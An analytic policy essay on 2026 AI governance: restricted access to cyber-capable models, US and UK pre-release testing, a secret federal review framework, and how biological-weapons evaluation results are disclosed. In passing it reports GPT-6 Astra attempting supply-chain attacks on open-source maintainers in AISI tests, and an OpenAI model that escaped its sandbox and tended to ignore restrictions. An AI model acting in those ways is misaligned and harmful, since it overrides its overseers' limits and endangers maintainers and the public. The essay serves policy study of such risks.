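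The delay kept less from the public than the dates suggest. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* discussed AISI's tests by 8 September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gave an outside company's view of the model's skill, including an average success rate of 59% on simulated operations, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI's own account was the most useful to open-source maintainers because it showed what a dishonest AI contributor might do. They could have used it on the day Astra went on sale, and it contained no unpatched flaws that would have justified waiting.

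On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than the 32-step network Mythos Preview had finished in April. AISI had not built an attack path into it. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run with the newer model took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a router misconfiguration gave the models an easier start than intended.

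GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on sale for two weeks. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the public version had stricter safeguards, and that wider access required an additional security review. This is a fair answer about ordinary customers, but it is less reassuring about someone who breaks the safeguards or steals the model.

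Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the results to urge organisations to find and deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also told them to disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need it and to take old ones offline. Organisations can follow this advice without access to a restricted model, but they can't install a patch within hours if the maintainer hasn't written one.

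### Who was left out, and who gained

Anthropic sensibly started with large, widely used suppliers. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. But a small hospital also has passwords, settings and custom software that no supplier will check, and it had little chance of meeting a standard based on harm to 100 million people. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 participants in June, at most about a thousandth of that number.

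It did let other businesses use Claude Security, a product based on its public models, to search their own code, and it let open-source maintainers apply for Mythos Preview through a separate programme. Since October, individuals who pay for Claude have been able to apply for the lowest of the three access levels, but the higher levels are open only to organisations.

Access also depends on where an organisation is. All eleven partners named in April were American. Under its October rules, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that a government could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for the highest level together with the US government. These are reasonable precautions against giving a hostile state a hacking tool, but they leave some honest defenders without help, and criminals who take over a poorly protected server in one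 country can use it to attack others.

Every additional user is another person whose access someone could steal. Anthropic normally logs what approved users do to look for misuse, and it has given those at the lowest level until 15 December to adopt a phishing-resistant login method. But defenders can lose their advantage without a theft. Within about a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports.

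In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for downloadable models. If that lag held, one of them would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. In November, about seven in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

Early access was also valuable commercially. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could improve their security products with a model that smaller competitors couldn't buy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could repair their cloud services first and sell access to Mythos Preview through them. Anthropic planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out. According to Fortune, OpenAI sees cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI won't name its first testers, so outsiders can't check whether it chose them for their importance to public safety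 or as future customers.

This can be a problem even if both companies act in good faith. The organisations with the most widely used software are often also the best customers, so a company could choose the same list whether it was prioritising security or sales. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best home for large projects of this kind. In October, Anthropic itself was still deciding who got access, with the US government helping to review applicants for the highest level.

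## Government access before release: the US framework of 2026

In October 2026 the US government began helping Anthropic decide which organisations could use its least restricted models for security work. Officials had first gained early access to new models through memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also required companies that trained the largest models to tell the government about their plans and safety tests, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

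### Testing by agreement

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*). According to MeriTalk, CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

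Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure the capabilities an attacker would get by stealing the model or finding a reliable jailbreak. Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials can presumably check a model's answers against secrets they couldn't show the company.

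By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name the models or give any results. CAISI does publish some information about what models can do, but in June the White House sent it a directive on its public reports. Gizmodo, following the Wall Street Journal, presented the directive as weakening CAISI.

A developer can learn from these tests that a filter is weak and fix it before launch, but CAISI cannot require the fix. The announcement refers only to "voluntary product improvements". Of the four qualities that Kolt and colleagues look for in a government recipient, CAISI is strongest in technical competence and weakest in authority.

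### What the order of June 2026 provides

Claude Mythos Preview led the White House to consider a larger role. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had just held two meetings with companies and trade groups about models like Mythos Preview. TechTarget notes that an early version of the resulting order reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model before release.

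President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June with a limit of 30 days. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process that would run roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether it is covered.
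3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely when it sees fit.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although press accounts often count them from the public launch, which could be weeks later. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April, so under this rule the government would have had access in about February or March. The order sets 30 days as a maximum and sets no minimum, so a developer could give access for only a weekend and still take part.

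The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) before deciding that a model is covered. NIST has a say in designing the process, but the order does not list it among those the director must consult on this decision. The Commerce Department had already made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government. A developer therefore had two official channels for the same unreleased model, one run by a civilian standards agency and the other led by an intelligence agency.

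The order gives officials access to a model but not a written account of how the company trained it, what staff have used it for or what has gone wrong. Mulani and Whittlestone warned in 2023 that access could not replace such reports. Thirty days gives officials little time to find out for themselves what the developer already knows.

Two other provisions concern the people who have to repair software. The Treasury leads the order's clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. One of its tasks is to "deconflict" scanning, which should mean that maintainers receive fewer duplicate reports from different companies. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Small organisations like these had little chance of joining Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

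The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies remained free to release powerful models. The law firm Skadden, however, thought the process could be a foundation for more substantial oversight. Its *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider leaving room for the 30 days in their release schedules. TechTarget pointed out that taking part might be an unofficial condition for companies with government contracts.

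The disclaimer covers only what that section authorises, and a later clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Officials used one of those powers ten days after the order.

### Two launches that officials changed

Anthropic had just released a new model in two versions, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for selected users. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to The Free Press Journal.

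According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the model's protections. If so, the letter should have included the details, because Anthropic was the company that could repair the weakness and had to work out what it was. Officials may have told it more in the talks that followed.

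Two weeks later the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations (Reuters, in TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). Fable 5 was available again worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government to strengthen the models' security.

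On 25 June, before GPT-5.6 was released, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Washenko (2026) summed up the news as "So much for voluntary review" in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*.

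OpenAI complied the next day. It gave the government its partners' names but did not publish them. It wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

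The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Given Anthropic's two-week average for patching a serious flaw, a partner that found one on the first day might just have had time to fix it. The delay was too short to give defenders much of a lead, but it may have given officials time to test the model's safeguards.

Google also gave the government access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for security work, before announcing it on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, mentions no change to that release.

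Officials changed both launches before the framework was ready and without the covered-model process. They used a legal order in one case and a request that OpenAI chose to follow in the other. Later effects would be harder to spot, because if a company moves a launch by two weeks after a private review, outsiders see only the new date and often never knew the old one.

### What the framework covers and what it misses

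The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework, and they met the 1 August deadline. The White House did not publish it, so its contents are known only from people who spoke to reporters. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly applies to models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. One of Nolan's sources said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "a risk to national security". Officials from several agencies review the models and want them as close to launch-ready as possible.

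The table compares this process with the testing that CAISI already does.

| | CAISI's agreements | The framework under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Capabilities and risks related to national security | Mainly hacking, which the benchmark measures |
| Stage | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release |
| Who leads | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; several agencies review them |
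| Who else gets the model early | The announcement provides for nobody | Partners that the developer and the government choose together |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, mostly on computer systems. The government tests the model first, the operators of power grids and banks then use it to find weaknesses in their own systems, and everyone else gets it once the worst flaws are patched. This sequence makes sense for attacks on computer systems.

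The same sequence would do little against a biological threat. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as covered under the benchmark. If a model was good at both, it would go to partners who protect infrastructure, and they could not improve the software that screens DNA orders. CAISI might find the problem through its broader agreements, but the companies that make synthetic DNA would then hear of it only if CAISI or the developer decided to tell them.

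The order also does not provide for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The NSA would have noticed the OpenAI model that escaped from its sandbox only for its skill at finding flaws, if at all. The model's tendency to ignore restrictions was a separate danger, which a benchmark of hacking skill does not measure.

The order would let a developer approach the government about a model still in development, which is close to what Pistillo and Stix wanted. But the preference for launch-ready models removes most of this benefit, because staff may have used such a model for months by then. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that the leaked framework misses many core AI safety concerns, including harmful capabilities that companies are still building or testing.

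The framework may restrict internal use in one case, during the review. Companies reportedly have to keep the model in a high-security environment that logs all access, and their employees "would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff could hardly use the model while officials study it, though the phrase might mean something narrower, such as a limit on who can access the copy set aside for the review. If Nolan is right, the restriction would last at most a month, at the end of the period in which staff use the model privately. It would also give companies a reason to submit a model for as short a time as possible.

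The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models, although the stage before release matters most for them because once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor users, add filters or withdraw it. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA anyway. American developers of open-weight models might be willing, but Nolan found that they did not know whether they could.

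### Should the rules be public?

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given the administration feedback on a draft. The next day officials went over the finished framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies that were not invited still did not know what was in it.

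The order classifies the benchmark. Axios reports that the threshold for a covered model is also classified, and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order neither classifies the framework itself nor requires the White House to publish it. An official defended keeping the framework private by saying that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This explains why the White House can withhold the framework but gives no reason for doing so.

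There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If developers could see the tasks, they could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score would be a less reliable measure of how it performs on unfamiliar software. A developer that wanted to avoid a review could train a model to fail the tasks. Publishing the threshold would also show foreign intelligence services how much hacking skill the US government finds alarming. But secrecy also means a company cannot run the test itself, so it may not know until late whether its next model will be covered.

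These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework. Knowing which agencies take part, how long they keep a model, what they may do with it and how they choose partners would not help anyone break into a computer. Some security details should stay private, such as where the government stores unreleased models, since a thief could use them, but officials could remove those details and publish the rest. Companies might speak more freely if their dealings with the NSA stay out of the news, but the government can publish general rules without revealing any company's secrets, and CAISI has announced its agreements without driving developers away.

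Critics object to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, argues that a rulebook for keeping companies from endangering the public cannot work if only the companies have read it. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". If the rules are secret as well as voluntary, the public cannot tell whether a company has broken them, so a company can skip the review or ignore its result without risking its reputation.

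Opponents of regulation also object. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The Next Web argues that secret thresholds and a 30-day preview create a gate that companies can't publicly assess or challenge. "Licensing" overstates what the order says, but it fairly describes how the launch of GPT-5.6 looked from outside. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to run the process where people can see and question it, and has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, to achieve this.

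Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. A company that attended the August meeting knows what the government will ask for and can plan its testing, security and launch dates around it, while a competitor that wasn't there has to guess or wait to be told. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from both left and right was asking the White House to publish the text. Forlini's sources said that various smaller companies also attended the meeting, so the division is not simply between large and small firms.

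Some people think that being left out could help firms trying to catch up, since they avoid a month's delay. Nolan reports a fear among open-source developers that customers may instead come to prefer closed models that the government has in effect approved. This seems most likely with buyers such as banks and hospitals, which must justify their choice of supplier. The process was never meant to certify that a model is safe, but because the rules are secret, buyers cannot see how little assurance a completed review might provide.

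Publishing the general terms would have few drawbacks and would answer much of this criticism. Small companies could prepare, and outsiders could check whether officials treat open-weight developers the same way as OpenAI. Publishing them would not settle whether the NSA or a civilian agency should be in charge.

### British testers lose and regain early access

In August it was also unclear whether foreign governments, including US allies, could count as trusted partners. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. Britain had the most to lose because its AISI had tested American models before release since 2024. That year, the American institute planned to work with AISI on the feedback the two gave to Anthropic and OpenAI.

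In September Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told both companies to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries a later Bloomberg story, describes this as a rule that the White House had to approve a model first, while Reuters calls it a request. Either way, it led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation.

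The request follows the logic of the June order, under which the American government sees a model before any other partner. The government may also have had a security reason, because each institute that holds an unreleased model is another place it could be stolen from, and the theft of a model with its safeguards removed would be especially dangerous. But AISI had handled such models for two years. If it had to wait for American approval, its tests would start later or miss the period before release, when a developer can still fix the problems that the tests find.

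Shutting out AISI would also have left the public more dependent on developers' own accounts of their models. AISI published detailed results on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, including the simulated attacks on software maintainers, while CAISI has not published the findings of many of its evaluations. A British test is often the best independent evidence that people outside government have about an American model.

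On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Rozen notes in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* that neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. Narayan confirmed the change the next day. The results AISI published on 1 December are consistent with the reversal, since they covered a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

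When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI has no legal right to see a model before release. It lost access when another government asked private companies to withhold it, and regained it through diplomacy. Narayan gave partial credit to a summit with King Charles III. A British law could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain. Washington could still object, but the companies would have a reason to resist.

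### Changes up to December 2026

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration has since added other arrangements. In late September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on monitoring their own models. On 4 October President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

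The task force may fill some of the order's gaps. Its reported charter includes biosecurity, the water supply, and whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get past safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force will also consider standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Clayton has promised that the government will be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). So far his task force can only make recommendations, which are due at the start of February 2027, 120 days after it began.

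On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the accord's signatories and set several dates, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December, and aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January. The White House's statement, as CNA reports it, contains no plan to publish the August framework. Under the accord, each company hires the auditor and its own board checks the results, so the new reports would go first to people inside the company. None of the published dates is for showing the reports to the government or the public.

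## Biological weapons tests: what is published and what is withheld

The American framework of 2026 depends on patches, because a repaired flaw is no longer useful to an attacker. Biological threats rarely have an equivalent fix. If a test shows that a model can guide someone through a dangerous laboratory procedure, the developer can train the model to refuse and filter its answers, but the procedure still works. Someone who has read about it can try again with another model, or without one. Details about a pathogen could therefore help attackers for many years, whereas publishing the details of a software flaw does most of its harm before users update.

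The people who can respond are also different. Biosecurity agencies can prepare for a particular kind of attack, companies that make synthetic DNA can check certain orders more closely, and other developers can test their own models for the same ability. All of them need to know roughly what a model can do and which step of an attack it helps with, but they seldom need its answers, which are usually the most dangerous part of a test.

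### Three kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a fixed set of questions, often called a benchmark. The developer compares the model's score with that of human experts. Several companies use the Virology Capabilities Test. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find on the web. A company can repeat such a test on every new model, but a high score shows only that the model knows the answers.

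In expert red-teaming, biologists use the model as an attacker might and judge how much it helps them. This is closer to real misuse, but the result depends on who the experts are and how hard they try.

The third kind, an uplift trial, measures how much AI improves people's performance. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either an AI model or only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and compare their results. These trials are slow and expensive, and most have tested written plans rather than laboratory work.

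A result also depends on which version of the model the testers used. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), which aims to make biological tests comparable across companies and countries, separates tests of an underlying model from tests of a complete system or its safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the two are the same model, except that Fable has extra safeguards that block some biology tasks. Testing Fable therefore shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model, while testing Mythos comes closer to showing what someone who stole the model could get.

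In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief on how widely to share the results of biological tests. It sorts information into three tiers: public, shared within trusted networks, and private to those responsible for fixing the problem. The table applies the brief's advice to each kind of test. The brief does not discuss transcripts, so the last row is an inference from its other advice.

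| | Question sets | Expert red-teaming | Uplift trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | In full for public sets, in outline for private ones | In outline, without the prompts that defeated safeguards | In outline; trusted experts may get the details |
| Score | Public, unless it exposes a weakness nobody has fixed | Overall level of risk | How each group performed |
| Human baseline | Public | The experts' qualifications and training | Performance without AI, and participants' experience |
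| Questions or tasks | At least one example, with hazardous details removed | Harmless examples only | Harmless examples only |
| Transcripts | Withhold hazardous answers | Withhold | Withhold, or release after screening |

The Forum would let a test's results change these rules. For example, a company should normally name the model it tested, but not if the test found a weakness that could significantly increase the risk. If a model crosses a dangerous threshold, the public might learn only the overall risk level. But if a company publishes details when its model scores low and withholds them when it scores high, attentive readers can infer the result. This does little harm if the company announces that the model crossed the threshold, but a company that wants to keep the result secret can't rely on withholding the details.

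### What STREAM asks for

The Forum's tiers mainly limit what a developer publishes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a minimum. Their standard for reporting chemical and biological question sets, written after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance: what kind of attacker and skill the test concerns, which scores would be reassuring or alarming, and an example question.
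- Construction and grading: how many questions there are, who wrote the answer key, and who or what marked the answers.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to get its best performance.
- Performance: typical and best scores, the margin of error and the number of runs.
- Baseline: how people did on the same test and who they were, or why there is no human comparison.
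- Interpretation: what the company concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it, and none otherwise.

The elicitation group matters because a low score may come from poor prompting or refusals, and only a real lack of knowledge would reassure someone worried about a stolen model. The standard also covers whether the company decided before the test what a score would mean. In a hypothetical example, a company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would only mean that more tests were needed. Because the company registered this threshold, it can't raise it after seeing the result.

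STREAM gives developers two ways to handle hazardous detail. A developer can black out the dangerous parts of an example question and its answer, as long as readers can still see what kind of task it is and how hard it is. If the developer has to leave something out entirely, it can give that material to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and include the body's statement about it in the report. A developer that uses this second option, called attestation, loses no points for the omission.

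The two documents disagree most about elicitation. Full marks under STREAM require a detailed account of the prompts, tools and extra training that testers used to get the most out of a model. The Forum would share these details only within trusted networks because an attacker could use the same techniques, though it acknowledges that many experts want them public. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours of work or the general approach. A company that follows this advice can get full marks under STREAM only if a third party vouches for the details it withholds.

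*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) compares STREAM with three detailed earlier reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with AI security institutes. For these companies, attestation would require little new disclosure, since the institutes would mostly need permission to publish their opinions.

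A company could get full marks on STREAM by perfectly describing a badly designed test, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe. The first version covers only question sets, apart from some preliminary guidance on uplift trials in an appendix, so the tests closest to real misuse have the least developed reporting rules.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) explains how it judged the model against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise and judgement to develop. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but concluded it had not reached CB-2.

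STREAM's criteria are designed for full reports, but they also help show how much readers can learn from a summary like the Hub. The Hub identifies the kind of attacker behind each threshold and describes what Anthropic did about the risk, but it gives much less detail about the evidence. For instance, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model released the same month, scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to CB-1. The Hub doesn't give the scores, the number of questions or a human baseline, and refers readers to the system cards for the complete published results.

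The CB-1 finding is easy to accept without much evidence because overestimating the model would lead to some unnecessary filtering. The CB-2 finding needs stronger support because a mistake would leave a more dangerous model with too little protection. The mistake could also carry over to Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic concluded were below CB-2 partly because Opus 5.5 was.

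Outsiders can check whether Anthropic applies its definitions consistently and whether the published results support its conclusions. Customers can also see some of the safeguards in use. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards than Sonnet 5.5, and they restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm. But outsiders can't repeat the most important tests, because those require a model without its filters. They have to trust that Anthropic got the model's best performance and chose suitable experts.

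MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the same kind of finding for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had used both automated tests and tests run by people to judge whether the model could replace the specialised expertise that a well-funded team would need. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Automated tests also measure ability unevenly. Haiku 5.5 did better on one part of an RNA test than Mythos 5.1, a far more capable model, but Haiku 5.5 struggled to use its predictions to design anything. The tests run by people therefore matter a great deal at this threshold, but they are harder for an outsider to repeat than a question set.

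In June, Anthropic acknowledged doubts about its finding that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, calling it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A biosecurity agency can learn from this that the model was only narrowly below the threshold, which is more useful than knowing only that the model did not reach it. The agency can't learn what kind of help to attackers it should prepare for.

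### A trial with 153 beginners

Researchers can sometimes publish almost everything about a biological test. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training but no technical guidance.

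Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, a small disadvantage, to 2.62 times, a substantial benefit.

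So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence either way. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing, so it doesn't show that AI made no difference.

The trial shows that a model's test scores can be a poor guide to how much it helps a beginner. The models were chosen for their strong results on biology question sets, but they often suggested the wrong materials in one of the core tasks, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

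The trial was much safer to publish because the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out a complete procedure for making anything dangerous. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publication and approved it. Less than a year earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had advised that the detailed methods of uplift trials should be shared only within trusted networks or kept private. The Forum helped fund this trial and had a representative on the advisory board, so its advice evidently allowed for exceptions.

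Readers can see the tasks, the definitions of success, the analysis plan, the computer code and the changes made along the way. After the trial, the team cut the amount of virus participants had to produce to a fifth of the original target, because the materials it had supplied made that target unrealistic. It did this before anyone analysing the results knew who had used AI. The list of public materials does not include the participants' conversations with the models. Other researchers could learn from those conversations where the models misled people, but someone would have to screen them first.

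Hong and colleagues do not name a decision about a model's release or safeguards that the trial influenced. They present the trial as a baseline for policy discussions and as a reason to test AI in real laboratories. Their paper appeared almost six months after the last session, too late to affect the first release of the models tested, and Anthropic and Google had newer models by then. They warn against treating the results as a worst case. The results also do not contradict Anthropic's view of Opus 5.5, a model released more than a year after the trial ended.

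### How much outsiders should see

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complains that Google and Anthropic both describe tests but withhold the results. He found this much more common in Google's brief account of Gemini 3 Pro than in Anthropic's 150 pages on Opus 4.5. His response to Anthropic's omissions was "I get it, but damn it." McCaslin and colleagues argue more formally for fuller disclosure, citing Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. Readers who see only a company's conclusions can't detect that kind of deception, or an honest mistake. Letting more people see the details would also improve the tests, which are still quite new.

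Those who fear misuse reply that hazardous information can't be taken back once it is published. A full description of the attack that experts worry about most could serve as a plan for carrying it out. The Forum therefore recommends wider sharing only when there is high confidence that sharing won't create such hazards.

How much a detail would help depends on the reader. In the trial, 71 of the 76 people who could search the whole internet failed to complete the core tasks, so an outline of a test would probably not help a beginner much. A trained biologist could do more with it, and CB-2 mainly concerns well-resourced teams that would include such people.

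The Forum says some experts argue that companies should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. A failed attempt usually contains less that an attacker could use, and outsiders need the evidence to judge the claim. Anthropic's CB-2 finding on Opus 5.5 is a claim of this kind. The argument is weaker close to a threshold, because a model that falls just short may still produce some dangerous answers. The questions used to test for new weapons may also be hazardous however the model answers them. Anthropic could still publish how many experts took part, how long they worked and what result would have counted as crossing the threshold.

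There are several compromises between full publication and secrecy, and they suit different parts of a test.

A hidden test set lets a company publish its score while the questions stay private. TakeoverBench quotes the Opus 4.5 system card, which describes the Virology Capabilities Test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", so companies can compare their models on the same questions. Keeping the questions within that group also makes it harder for other developers to train on the answers. But if a hidden set contains mistakes, few people can find them. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that even some well-known public biology sets probably contain errors. Canada's AI safety institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to document their datasets as well as their methods. A company can do this for a hidden set by describing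 how experts wrote and checked the questions.

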